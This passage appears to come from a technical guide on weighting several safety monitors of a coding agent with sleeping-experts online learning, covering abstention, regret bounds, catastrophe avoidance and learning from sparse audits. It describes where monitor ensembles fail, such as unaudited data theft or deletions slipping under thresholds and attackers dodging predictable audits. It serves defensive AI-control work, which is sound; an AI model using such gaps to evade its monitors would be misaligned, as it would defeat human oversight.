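If a silent monitor were assigned zero loss because it made no mistake, an ordinary algorithm that shrinks each weight according to its monitor's loss would reward silence. In round 1, it would multiply A's weight by 0.8, B's by 0.2 and C's by 1. After rescaling, the weights would be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so C would have the largest weight without having made a prediction.

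The error grows with every round. Suppose the general judge and the secrets scanner both assign 95% to the correct outcome whenever they are awake, for a loss of 0.051 each time. Over 1,000 cases, the judge would have a total loss of 51 and the scanner, awake on 20 of them, a total loss of 1. The scanner's weight would then be more than 10²¹ times the judge's, although the two are equally accurate.

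A fixed penalty for silence fails too, because some rounds are much easier than others. Suppose the algorithm's loss is 0.01 on the 99% of cases that are routine and 1 on the 1% that are hard, an average of about 0.02. If the penalty equals this average, a specialist that speaks only on hard cases receives a penalty about 0.01 larger than the algorithm's loss in every routine round. After 1,000 cases, this excess would cut its weight by a factor of about 18,000. A specialist in routine cases would have an unfair advantage, because its penalty for staying silent on a hard case would be only 0.02, while the algorithm's loss would be 1.

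Chow's rule also uses a fixed penalty, but uses it to decide when a single monitor should abstain. The penalty here determines how much weight the monitor has when it next gives a verdict.

An operator may sometimes want to discourage abstention. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes an algorithm that abstains when too little of the total weight supports either verdict. It then increases the weight of every expert that made a prediction, so those that abstained lose relative weight. This makes sense if undecided cases are a serious problem and any expert could have helped. But a secrets scanner would wrongly lose relative weight whenever the other monitors could not settle a case that had nothing to do with secrets.

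### Monitors that are partly confident

A monitor need not be fully awake or fully silent. In Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, each expert reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 before the outcome is known. The algorithm multiplies the expert's weight by *c* when it makes the forecast. It then charges the expert:

*c* × the expert's own loss + (1 − *c*) × the algorithm's loss

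Suppose two monitors have equal weights. The first has a confidence of 1 and a loss of 0.2, and the second has a confidence of 0.5 and a loss of 0.8. The algorithm's loss here is the weighted average of the monitors' losses. The first monitor counts twice as much as the second, so that average is 0.4. The update then assigns the second monitor a loss of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If its confidence were 0, the update would assign it the algorithm's loss, as in the abstention trick.

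Confidence in this sense is separate from the probability of harm. When only 0.2% of actions are harmful, a prediction of 50% is alarming at full confidence but has no effect at a confidence of 0. A probe trained on short prompts, for example, could output lower confidence as prompts get longer instead of abstaining beyond some fixed length.

Gaillard and colleagues also give each expert its own learning rate, which sets how strongly one outcome changes its weight. The rate falls as the squared differences between the loss assigned to the expert and the algorithm's loss add up. These differences are zero when the expert abstains, so the weight of a scanner that gives verdicts on 2% of cases still adjusts quickly after its first few, even if the general judge has already given thousands.

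### Splitting one monitor into several

SBayes gives each monitor one weight for all cases on which it is awake. One weight is a poor fit for a general judge that assesses deletions well but often misjudges ignored instructions. The operator can enter a separate copy of the judge for each type of action, awake only on that type, and SBayes will learn a weight for each copy.

Freund and colleagues show how much computation such splitting can save. Suppose an algorithm has to predict the next bit in a sequence from the previous five. There are 32 possible patterns of five bits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible tables that assign a prediction to each pattern. An algorithm that treats every table as an expert needs that many weights. An algorithm that uses specialists, each awake after a single pattern and always predicting the same bit, needs only 64 weights and has the same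 guarantee against the best table.

Researchers still use the model this way. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) builds on a 2022 method by Tosh and Hsu that uses sleeping experts for multi-group learning, where a single predictor has to do well on each of many groups of inputs. Each copy learns only from its own cases, so an operator has to wait a long time for reliable weights on rare types of action.

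### Adding and removing monitors

An operator who adds a monitor midway has to choose its starting weight. Mourtada and Maillard treat the new monitor as a specialist that has been silent since the first round. A silent specialist is counted as having made the same forecasts as the algorithm, so the new monitor's starting weight follows from the algorithm's past loss.

Suppose a fourth monitor, D, joins the example after round 2 on equal terms with the others. It receives a quarter of the total weight, and the other three each keep three-quarters of their weight, so A has 0.400, B 0.166, C 0.184 and D 0.250. The operator does not need to know in advance how many monitors will join, or reserve any weight for them.

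A quarter of the total weight is a lot for a monitor with no record. The operator can instead let D enter at a tenth of the standard weight, which gives it about 3% of the total. If D's loss is 0.1 lower than the algorithm's in each round, D will need about 20 more rounds to reach a quarter. That delay is reasonable for protection against a bad newcomer, provided that outcomes are not too scarce. Entering a retrained monitor as a new one is also safer, since the existing weight is based on the old version's record.

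Removing a monitor is simpler, because the operator can leave it silent. Blum tested a rule that permanently dropped calendar experts whose weight fell below a set fraction of the highest weight. For predictions of the day of a meeting, a cutoff of one hundred-thousandth left accuracy at 55.8%, the same as keeping every expert, while a cutoff of one hundredth lowered it to 51.7%. A poor early record is therefore a weak reason to drop a monitor, particularly if conditions may change.

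### Following changes over time

Under SBayes, a monitor that did badly for months can take a long time to regain weight, even if a new version of the agent makes it the best one available. Freund and colleagues address this by imagining, for each monitor and each possible interval of rounds, a specialist that makes the monitor's predictions during that interval and abstains otherwise. If A is best for the first 400 rounds and B is best afterwards, a mixture of two such specialists describes the switch exactly, and Theorem 1 applies to that mixture.

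Although there are infinitely many copies, the algorithm only has to track one number per monitor, the total weight of the copies that are awake. This is enough because all the copies of a monitor that are awake in a given round make the same prediction. As old copies fall asleep and new ones wake up, each monitor keeps receiving new weight.

*A closer look at adaptive regret* (Adamskyi, Koolen-Wijkstra and colleagues, 2016) proves that this construction leads to an existing algorithm called Fixed Share. After the usual update, Fixed Share pools a small fraction *α* of every monitor's weight and divides the pool equally among all the monitors.

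With three monitors and *α* = 1%, no weight can fall below about 0.3%. Suppose a monitor's weight would have dropped to one in a million without sharing, and its loss is now 0.5 lower than the other monitors' in each round. Sharing cuts the time it needs to reach half of the total weight from about 28 rounds to about 11. A larger *α* speeds up recovery but also pulls the weights towards equality when nothing has changed. Mourtada and Maillard avoid choosing a fixed value by setting *α* to 1/*t* in round *t*, so the algorithm shares less as evidence accumulates.

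Fixed Share can erase what the algorithm has learned about a specialist. In this form, the sharing step also applies to silent monitors, moving their weights 1% closer to an equal share in each round. A scanner that is awake on 2% of cases is silent for about 50 rounds at a time and would lose roughly 40% of any earned advantage over that stretch. The operator can prevent this by sharing weight only among the monitors awake in that round. A scanner whose weight has fallen very low will then recover only through its own verdicts, which is slower but based on evidence about that scanner.

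### Calendars and text

In the calendar experiments, Blum tested the weights by fixing them all at 1, which gave the specialists equal votes. Average accuracy fell from 63% to 52% for the first user and from 62% to 56% for a second. The specialists could still learn from their own cases, so the difference comes from the weights alone.

The update rule in these experiments halved a specialist's weight after a mistake and multiplied it by 1.5 if the specialist was right when the combined prediction was wrong. Accuracy dropped when Blum also rewarded specialists for being right along with the combined prediction. In SBayes, too, a monitor gains no weight by matching the combined forecast. A simple tally of each monitor's correct verdicts would reward monitors for being right along with the combined prediction, and the results suggest that it would produce worse weights.

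Delays in updating also lowered accuracy. When the system could learn only overnight, its accuracy fell from 63% to 59% for the first user and from 62% to 56% for the second. With a larger set of features, accuracy for the second user fell from 63% to 51%. An operator who reviews audits in weekly batches should expect some loss of accuracy too, though it may be smaller because most people's calendars probably change faster than a monitor's reliability does.

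Text classification is closer to what many monitors do. Each specialist predicts only when a certain word or phrase appears, so almost all of them abstain on any one document. In *Context-sensitive learning methods for text categorization*, Cohen and Singer evaluated one such algorithm, sleeping-experts for phrases, on several large problems alongside RIPPER, a program that learns classification rules. Freund and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the specialist method is useful in practice, with vocabularies on the order of 100,000 words.

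### Exam answers and option prices

Kalnishkan's exam data has the same form as monitoring, with a yes-or-no outcome and log loss. It contains about 4.85 million records of students answering practice questions. Each student had nine specialists, each predicting a fixed chance of a correct answer, from 10% to 90%, and each question had nine more. On each record, the 18 specialists for that student and question made predictions and the rest abstained.

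The combined forecast had an average loss of 0.253 (using base-10 logarithms, for which always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.301). It beat both of the sources it drew on, since the best constant prediction for each question, chosen in hindsight, had a loss of 0.263 and the best for each student had 0.274.

On a separate test set, however, its loss was 0.272, compared with 0.257 for a standard statistical model that adds the student's ability to the question's easiness on the log-odds scale. A strong student facing an easy question is more likely to succeed than you would predict from either fact alone, and a weighted average cannot express this. The comparison somewhat favors the standard model, which had access to later answers from other students, but the result fits the earlier warning that SBayes does not add up evidence.

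Kalnishkan also tested specialists that predicted the volatility implied by stock-option prices. Each one used the latest trade within a range of neighbouring strike prices (the prices at which the option's holder may buy or sell). Specialists with the widest ranges did badly alone but improved the combination. Overall, the method did about as well as a standard regression. A monitor with poor average accuracy may likewise be worth including if it does well on some part of the traffic.

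### Electricity demand and temperature

*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) applies the specialist method to forecasts of next-day electricity demand, hourly for Slovakia and half-hourly for France, and adapts Fixed Share to specialists. The experts specialised in periods such as winter or holidays, so the forecaster could tell from the calendar which ones would be active.

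Knowing when a specialist will be useful is much harder in weather forecasting. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026) combined 11 forecasts for 33 French weather stations. Seven were always active. The other four were deliberately too cold or too warm on average, so they were useful mainly when the ordinary forecasts were badly wrong. An algorithm that kept all 11 active soon gave those four almost no weight and could not restore it in time for a sudden cold spell.

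The team therefore trained a separate model to predict the error of the combined forecast. This model activated the two cold specialists if it predicted that the forecast would be at least 0.5°C too warm, and the two warm ones if it predicted at least 0.5°C too cold. A specialist's weight did not change while it was inactive.

| | Typical error (root mean square) | Error exceeded 5% of the time |
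|---|---|---|
| All forecasts always awake | 1.24°C | 2.53°C |
| Four specialists woken when needed | 1.21°C | 2.46°C |
| Best fixed mixture, chosen in hindsight | 1.23°C | 2.50°C |

These averages cover about three and a half years of forecasts. The improvement in typical error was statistically significant for 36% of station and forecast horizon combinations, while the improvement in large errors was significant for only about 6%. The gains were greater in difficult conditions. For early-winter temperatures within one degree of freezing, when forecasters must distinguish rain from snow, typical error fell from 1.45°C to 1.29°C. In the mountain town of Chamonix, the typical error of two-day forecasts fell from 1.68°C to 1.54°C. At four stations in southern France, the method did not reduce large errors.

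Some of the gain may have come from new information rather than from letting forecasts sleep. The model that woke the specialists used the latest observed temperature, which the original combination did not have. Pfitzner's team also tried Fixed Share, which made the forecasts noisier. They think it suits lasting changes better than brief events in which a usually poor forecast becomes the best. By the same logic, Fixed Share would suit a change to a new version of the coding agent, while a wake-up rule would suit an occasional burst of unusual activity.

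To find out what limited the method, the team replaced each part with an ideal version. With a perfect wake-up rule, the typical error would have been 1.08°C. With specialists that made no error whenever the existing rule woke them, it would have been 0.89°C. The team concludes that better specialists would help more than a better rule, but 0.89°C is unattainable because no forecast is free of error. Better timing alone could have reduced the error by about a tenth with the same four specialists.

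## What the regret guarantee promises and what it leaves out

The update rules above limit sleeping regret. An operator may want something stronger, such as a signal that does as well as always following the best monitor available, but that is much harder to guarantee.

### Three definitions of regret

Gaillard, Saha and Dan (2022), in *One Arrow, Two Kills*, compare three definitions. They differ in what the learner has to match:

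- *Sleeping regret* compares the learner with one monitor, on that monitor's awake rounds only.
- *Ranking regret* compares it with a fixed order of all the monitors. In every round, the comparison uses the highest-ranked monitor that is awake.
- *Policy regret* compares it with a table that names one awake monitor for every possible awake set.

Policies include every ranking, as well as rules that no single ranking can express. For example, a policy can put the probe ahead of the general judge when only those two are awake, but put the judge ahead of the probe when the code critic is awake too.

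Low sleeping regret does not imply low ranking regret. Suppose monitor B is awake for 1,000 rounds and has a loss of 0.2 in each. Monitor A is awake only for the first 500, with a loss of 0.1 in each, and monitor C only for the last 500, with a loss of 0.3 in each. A learner that follows A and then C has a total loss of 200, the same as B's. It also matches A and C while they are awake, so its sleeping regret is zero against all three. A learner that followed the ranking A, B, C would have switched to B halfway through, for a total loss of 150. The first learner's ranking regret is 50 because it followed the worse of two awake monitors for the last 500 rounds.

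| Regret | Comparisons with 4 monitors | Comparisons with 20 monitors | Efficient when an adversary controls both availability and losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 4 | 20 | Yes |
| Ranking | 24 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | No, under standard assumptions |
| Policy | 20,736 | a number with about a million digits | No, under standard assumptions |

"Efficient" here means that regret per round shrinks towards zero while the computation grows only polynomially with the number of monitors.

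### Why rankings are hard to learn

To see the difficulty, suppose every input has a list of yes-or-no features. For each feature, one monitor is awake only when the feature is present and another only when it is absent, and both answer "harmful" whenever they are awake. One more monitor is always awake and always answers "harmless". Ranking a few feature monitors first and the "harmless" monitor next gives a rule such as "harmful if the action uses the network or lies outside the project". A learner with low ranking regret would predict almost as well as the best rule of this kind, even when none of them fits the data perfectly.

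That ability would also solve an old problem, learning DNF formulas from examples. A DNF formula is a list of alternatives, each a combination of conditions, such as "(uses the network and runs at night) or (deletes files and lacks a ticket)". In *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Kale, Lee and Pál (2015) report that the best known algorithm's running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of variables. The difficulty remains even without an adversary, when every round is an independent draw from one fixed source, as long as availability and losses can be correlated. Monitors often have this correlation because they tend to abstain on cases they would get wrong.

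*Dying Experts* (Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta, 2019) says that the hardness result for the ranking problem covers only a restricted class of algorithms, so some papers overstate the evidence when they call the problem NP-hard. *Dying Experts* also credits the link to DNF formulas to later work by Kanade and Steinke (2014).

Vardi (2026) makes the link more convincing in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*. The paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF formulas of polynomial size if "learning with errors" is hard enough. Learning with errors is the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a hidden solution from random ones, and much of modern cryptography relies on this problem being hard. Combined with the earlier work, this means that an efficient algorithm for ranking regret would refute a widely used cryptographic assumption.

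An operator with only a few monitors can still keep policy regret low. With four monitors and log loss, the operator can keep separate weights for each of the 15 possible awake sets. A set of *k* monitors adds at most ln *k* to the regret, so total policy regret is at most 9.9. With 20 monitors there are about a million possible sets, but only those that occur add to the regret. If only 30 different awake sets occur, each with four monitors, the bound is about 42. In the hard construction, by contrast, almost every round can bring a new awake set.

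Researchers have also found efficient algorithms for easier versions of the problem. *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (Saha, Gaillard and Valko, 2020) assumes that each option is available at random, independently of the other options and of the losses. Its algorithm limits policy regret to 20*K*²√(*T* ln *T*) + 1 for *K* options and *T* rounds, even though the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. With four monitors, this limit is smaller than the number of rounds only after about 1.5 million rounds. The independence assumption is also a poor fit for monitors that abstain on difficult cases.

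Shayestehmanesh and colleagues show that if monitors never return after dropping out, at most 2^(*K*−1) rankings of *K* monitors behave differently from one another. For 20 monitors that is 524,288, and an efficient algorithm can track them in groups. This result applies when an operator is retiring old monitors, but not when specialists repeatedly abstain and return.

For specialists, Gaillard, Saha and Dan propose *internal sleeping regret*. For each pair of monitors, it measures how much lower the learner's loss would have been if it had followed the second monitor in the rounds when it followed the first and the second was awake. In the example above, the learner followed C for 500 rounds while B was awake, so its regret for that pair is 50. Their algorithm keeps this regret low even against an adversary. Low internal sleeping regret always implies low sleeping regret, and it also implies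 low ranking regret when the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

### Counting only a monitor's awake rounds

The ln *N* bound on sleeping regret with *N* monitors applies to log loss. A decision to allow or block an action often has a bounded loss instead, such as 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The worst-case regret then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*. If all the monitors flip coins, the luckiest one will have a lower total loss than any learner, by an amount of order √(*T* ln *N*).

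For a specialist, *T* should be the number of rounds on which it was awake. Suppose there are 20 monitors and 100,000 rounds, and one monitor is awake on 400 of them. With *T* = 100,000, √(*T* ln *N*) is about 547. The loss never exceeds 1 per round, so a limit of 547 is no constraint over 400 rounds. With *T* = 400, the limit is about 35, or 0.09 per awake round.

The early bounds depended on the total number of rounds because the algorithms used a single learning rate *η* for all monitors. Ignoring constants, the regret against a monitor is at most (ln *N*)/*η* + *η* × (its awake rounds). For a monitor that is awake on all 100,000 rounds, the best rate is about 0.0055. At that rate, the first term alone is 547 for the specialist. The specialist's best rate is 0.087, which lowers its bound to 69 but raises the always-awake monitor's bound to about 8,700. Keeping both bounds low therefore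 requires a separate learning rate for each monitor, or an algorithm that doesn't use one.

AdaNormalHedge, by Luo and Schapire, has no learning rate to set. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, describe it as probably the most effective algorithm for sleeping regret. It records two numbers for each monitor. *R* is the sleeping regret so far, and *C* is the sum of the absolute differences between the algorithm's loss and the monitor's. The weight depends on both:

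*w* = ½[Φ(*R* + 1, *C* + 1) − Φ(*R* − 1, *C* + 1)], where Φ(*R*, *C*) = exp(max(0, *R*)² / 3*C*)

A monitor with a lead of *R* = 10 has a weight of 0.254 if *C* is 50 but only 0.018 if *C* is 400, because a lead of 10 is more likely to be luck when the losses have differed more often. The algorithm's average sleeping regret is of order √(ln *N* / awake rounds).

The constants hidden by "of order" matter in practice. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* derives them for a related algorithm with separate learning rates. With those constants, the proved limit in the example with 400 awake rounds is 223 rather than 35. The monitor would need more than 12,000 awake rounds to bring the limit down to 0.1 per awake round. Actual regret is usually well below such worst-case limits, but the simple formula is not a forecast of it.

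### A bound that counts disagreements

Gaillard and colleagues, in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, prove a tighter guarantee for monitors that report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *L* is the algorithm's loss in a round and *ℓ* is the monitor's, then:

Σ *c*(*L* − *ℓ*) ≤ *C*₁ √(ln *N* × Σ *c*²(*L* − *ℓ*)²) + *C*₂

Both sums run over all rounds, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ barely grow with time. For a monitor that is either awake or silent, *c* is 1 or 0, and the left side is its sleeping regret.

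The main term, the square root, shrinks in proportion to the specialist's confidence, as it should. If the specialist reports a confidence of 0.1 instead of 1 on each of its 400 awake rounds, this term falls tenfold, from 35 to 3.5. An earlier bound by Blum and Mansour would fall only by a factor of about three. *C*₂ does not shrink, so the guarantee means little for a monitor that has hardly any confidence or has spoken only a few times.

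The bound also grows only on rounds where the monitor's loss differs from the algorithm's. If the two losses differ by 0.5 on 40 of the monitor's 400 rounds and match on the rest, the main term is 5.5. With the constants from *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, the full bound is 55 instead of 223.

This helps when harm is rare and misses are much worse than false alarms. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and losses are scaled so that a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.01. In a day with 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, the squared differences add up to at most about 21, because each harmless action adds at most 0.0001. If there are 20 monitors, the main term for one that is awake all day equals about eight misses. The older formula gives 173, although only 20 misses are possible. With the proved constants, even the tighter limit is 66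 misses after one day, which is useless. After a year, it is 821 misses out of 7,300 harmful actions, provided the operator learns every outcome.

### Many overlapping groups at once

A signal can have low regret overall and still do badly on one group of inputs. Blum and Lykouris show how sleeping regret can prevent this, even when groups overlap. The operator enters each monitor once for all inputs and adds a copy for each group, like the copies of the general judge described earlier. A single action might belong to the groups "deletions", "production systems" and "new users", so the copies for all three would be awake. An algorithm with low sleeping regret then does nearly as well on each group as the best monitor for that group.

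Adding groups raises the bound surprisingly little. With 20 monitors and 50 groups, there are 1,020 copies, but the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it is only about 50% higher than with 20 monitors and no groups. Keeping separate weights for every combination of groups could require up to 2⁵⁰ sets, most of which would never receive enough data.

The same method can turn a set of labelled cases into one fixed signal. In general, the signal's excess error on a group (its error above that of the group's best monitor) shrinks as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labelled cases from that group. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (October 2026) proves that the excess error can shrink as 1/*n* for some groups. Four times as many cases would cut the limit on excess error for those groups to a quarter rather than a half. The algorithm does not need to know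 which groups these are, and the others keep the slower rate.

One condition that allows the faster rate divides a group into parts, each made up of inputs with exactly the same group memberships. On each part, the best monitor for the group must beat every monitor that differs from it, and must do so by some fixed margin. A margin over the group as a whole is not enough. The paper constructs settings with only that overall margin in which every learner has at least a 28% chance of an excess error of 1/(14√*n*) or more on some group. All these rates also assume that cases are drawn at random from one source, so they do not apply to an attacker who changes tactics.

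Even with the group guarantee, adding a reasonable monitor can also make the signal worse. In an example from Blum and Lykouris, adapted here to monitors, a probe has a loss of 0 on half of the actions and 1 on the other half. A specialist covers only that second half, with a loss of 0.2. AdaNormalHedge learns to follow the specialist where it is awake and the probe elsewhere, so its average loss approaches 0.1. If a general judge with a loss of 0.2 on every action is added, the algorithm gives the probe little weight because of the probe's poor overall record, and often follows the judge even where the probe has no loss. The algorithm's average loss then rises to at least 0.15.

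The guarantee still holds here, because 0.15 is better than the judge's 0.2 and the probe's overall 0.5. The operator could fix the problem by adding a copy of the probe that is awake only on the first half, but would first have to recognise that the first half is a separate group.

### Error rates that no signal can match

The group guarantee holds when each mistake counts equally for every group the input belongs to. Blum and Lykouris prove it can fail when the aim is to minimise the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate.

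Suppose 100 actions come from a compromised account and 100 are backup jobs, with 20 in both groups. The other 80 actions from the account are all harmful, and the other 80 backup jobs are all harmless. Ten of the 20 shared actions are harmful, and nothing distinguishes them from the other ten.

One monitor is built for the compromised account. It flags the 80 actions in its group that fall outside the overlap and clears the 20 shared ones. It misses ten of 90 harmful actions and has no false positives, so its miss rate and false positive rate average 1/18, or 5.6%. A second monitor, built for backups, clears the 80 actions in its group that fall outside the overlap and flags the 20 shared ones. It misses no harmful actions but wrongly flags ten of 90 harmless ones, so its average is also 5.6%.

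Any single signal has to treat the shared actions the same way for both groups. If it flags them all, its false-positive rate for the compromised account is 100%, because all ten of that group's harmless actions are shared. If it clears them all, its miss rate for backups is 100%. Flagging half of them at random gives both groups an average of 27.8%, and no other choice can bring both groups below that, however much data the operator has.

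The problem disappears if the operator counts errors instead of comparing rates. Each monitor makes ten errors in its own group of 100, and any combined signal that is right outside the overlap also makes ten in each group. Rates cause the problem because one false alarm on a shared action adds 10 percentage points to the false-positive rate for the compromised account but only 1.1 points to the rate for backups. An operator who wants group guarantees should therefore set fixed costs for a miss and a false alarm, rather than require the best achievable recall and false-positive rate in every group at once, which may be impossible.

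### Low regret and a single disaster

Regret compares the combined signal only with the monitors the operator has. If they all give a new kind of attack a 0.2% chance of being harmful, the combined signal will too, and its regret will be zero. When every monitor abstains, there is nothing to compare the signal with, and Kale and colleagues leave such rounds out of the calculation.

Regret is also a total, so it doesn't show how the losses are spread over time. Suppose SBayes starts with 20 monitors at equal weights and the first harmful action arrives. One monitor gives it a 90% chance of being harmful and the other 19 give it 0.2%. The combined forecast is only 4.7%, so a pipeline that blocks actions above 50% would let this one through. The algorithm's loss exceeds the best monitor's by 2.95, just within the guarantee of ln 20, or about 3.0. After the outcome, the best monitor's weight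 rises from 5% to 96%, but this is too late if the action deleted the only copy of a database.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object to regret guarantees in general because the usual goal, that average regret approaches zero, still allows any number of mistakes of any size over a long enough time. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages only 0.01 per round. If that were a 1% chance of catastrophe in every round, the chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

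In the model, each round has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. It may ask a mentor what to do, much as an operator may ask a person to check an action before it runs. The goal is for both the *total* regret and the share of rounds on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

Without further assumptions, any algorithm that asks for help on a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. An algorithm can avoid this if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of rules that an ordinary online learner could learn, and if advice about one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations. It can then act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible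 Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to settings where actions can permanently change what happens next.

The assumption about similar situations is the hardest to accept in monitoring, because an attacker looks for harmful actions that closely resemble harmless ones.

### The case for using regret anyway

The single-miss objection is correct, but an operator who sets weights from past data, uses a majority vote or blocks whenever any monitor flags can also miss an irreversible action. Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result covers every algorithm that rarely asks for help. In practice, the operator can require a person's approval for irreversible actions such as deleting a production database, whatever the combined signal, and use learned weights for the many decisions where a mistake is recoverable.

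For those decisions, low regret limits how often the same mistake can recur. Suppose a specialist is awake only on one kind of attack and always gives it a probability of at least 90%, and no other monitor gives a higher one. Each time the combined forecast falls below 50%, the algorithm's loss exceeds the specialist's by at least 0.59. The total excess is at most ln 20, so this can happen at most five times. Fixed weights offer no such limit, so the same attack could succeed every day.

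The guarantee also needs far weaker assumptions than the methods that work from past cases. It holds even if the monitors' errors are not independent and the agent and its attackers change their behavior. If the operator enters the likelihood-ratio score as one of five monitors with equal starting weights, as suggested earlier, SBayes's total log loss over the whole deployment can exceed that score's by at most ln 5, about 1.6. That is a small extra loss to accept for protection in case the score stops working, as long as the operator learns the outcomes that the updates need.

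## Learning when only audited cases reveal the truth

The update rules need outcomes, but the coding agent's operator mostly learns the outcomes of actions that the combined signal flags. People rarely audit the harmful actions that the signal misses, so a monitor that overlooks one type of harm can keep a high weight indefinitely.

Suppose SBayes has given monitor A 95% of the weight and monitor B 5%, and people audit every action with a combined forecast above 5%. A new kind of data theft appears. Monitor A gives it a 0.1% chance of being harmful and monitor B gives it 60%. The combined forecast is 3.1%, so nobody audits the action and the weights stay the same. One audit would have raised B's weight to 97%.

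B's false alarms are more likely to reach an auditor. If B gives a harmless action a 60% chance of being harmful and A gives it 4%, the combined forecast is 6.8%. An audit finds nothing wrong, and B's weight falls to 2.1%. Treating unaudited actions as harmless would make matters worse, because B would lose more than half its weight each time it alone recognised a theft.

### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, after a problem that David Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 1992. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) gives a version in which an orchard has to sell or taste each apple. The orchard loses one unit for every rotten apple it sells and one for every healthy apple it tastes, since nobody will buy a tasted apple. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten. For the operator,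 selling corresponds to allowing an action and tasting to auditing it.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm, EXP4.AT, for combining monitors under this kind of feedback. It flags an action with probability roughly equal to the total weight of the monitors that flag it. The probability never drops below a small floor, so the algorithm occasionally flags an action that every monitor labels harmless. Over *T* rounds with *N* monitors, it makes on average at most 3√(*T* ln *N*) more mistakes than the best monitor. This limit is only about four times the one for full feedback.

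When harm is rare, that limit stays too loose to be useful for a long time. With 20 monitors and 100,000 actions, the limit is about 1,640 mistakes, but a pipeline that allowed everything would make only 200, because only that many actions are harmful. The limit falls below the number of harmful actions only after about 6.7 million actions, or nearly two years.

Raman and colleagues also show why rare harm is the difficult case. Suppose exactly one pattern of action is harmful, and it isn't known in advance. With full feedback, the learner can allow everything until the first harmful action reveals the pattern, so it makes one mistake. If it sees outcomes only for the actions it flags, it has to keep flagging harmless patterns to find the harmful one, and in the worst case its mistakes grow as √*T*. Even with this limited feedback, it would make only one mistake if every pattern except one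 were harmful, because it could flag everything until it found the exception.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that sees the whole batch of cases and picks which one to judge next, as an operator might with a day's backlog. Even when the learner chooses the order, worst-case regret still grows roughly as the square root of the number of cases if no available rule fits every case.

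*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that learning is possible without random flags, though the worst-case number of mistakes can be somewhat higher. An operator facing attackers still has little reason to give up randomness, because an attacker who can predict the audits can avoid them.

### When every label has a price

In the apple-tasting model, auditing a harmful action adds no loss, because auditing was the right decision. But a random check on an action that the pipeline would have handled correctly takes an auditor's time whatever it finds. Antos and colleagues describe a spam filter that can ask the user for the correct label, where each request adds as much loss as a mistake. Worst-case regret over *T* rounds then grows as *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

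The difference comes from which decisions reveal something. A learner that is unsure whether to taste or sell an apple can taste it and learn the answer with little extra loss. A spam filter learns nothing from labeling an email "spam" or "legitimate". To learn, it has to ask the user, which never incurs less loss than the correct label, so it must accept some loss purely to get information.

The exponent follows from a short calculation. Suppose the operator audits *m* of *T* actions at random. Regret on the audited actions is about √*m*. Each audited action represents *T*/*m* actions, so regret over all *T* actions is about *T*/*m* × √*m* = *T*/√*m*. Counting each audit as one unit of loss adds *m*, which makes the total about *T*/√*m* + *m*. For a million actions, the total is about 32,600 with 1,000 audits, 20,000 with 10,000, and 103,000 with 100,000. The total is smallest when *m* is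 of order *T*^(2/3), and it is then also of order *T*^(2/3).

No algorithm can improve the rate. After *m* audits, the operator knows the difference between two monitors' error rates only to within about 1/√*m*. If the true difference is about that size, any algorithm risks following the worse monitor much of the time, which adds on the order of *T*/√*m* errors over *T* actions. With 10,000 audits, the uncertainty is about one percentage point, or 10,000 errors in a million actions.

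If an audit costs *c* times as much as a mistake, the lowest achievable total grows as *c*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3), so making audits eight times as expensive only doubles it. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) gives a lower bound with the same dependence on cost for a related problem.

Audits are more useful if they happen before the action runs, because they also correct the decision. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case, with the example of a platform that can send at most *k* of its *T* posts to human reviewers. If the reviews are the only feedback, regret is of the order of the smaller of *T*/√*k* and *T*²/*k*². For a million posts and 10,000 reviews, both are 10,000, so correcting the decisions doesn't improve the rate. With 100,000 reviews, *T*/√*k* is about 3,200 and *T*²/*k*²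 is 100. The coding agent's operator, who can audit 1% of actions, reaches a million actions and 10,000 audits after 100 days, and gets the extra benefit only after that. After a year, *T*/√*k* is about 19,100, while *T*²/*k*² is still 10,000.

### Sharing random audits among groups

Blum and Lykouris extend their guarantees for overlapping groups to settings where the learner must pay to see a label. Their results also apply to apple tasting, where the learner sees labels only for the cases it flags, because it can flag the cases it wants to audit and ignore the labels from any others it flags.

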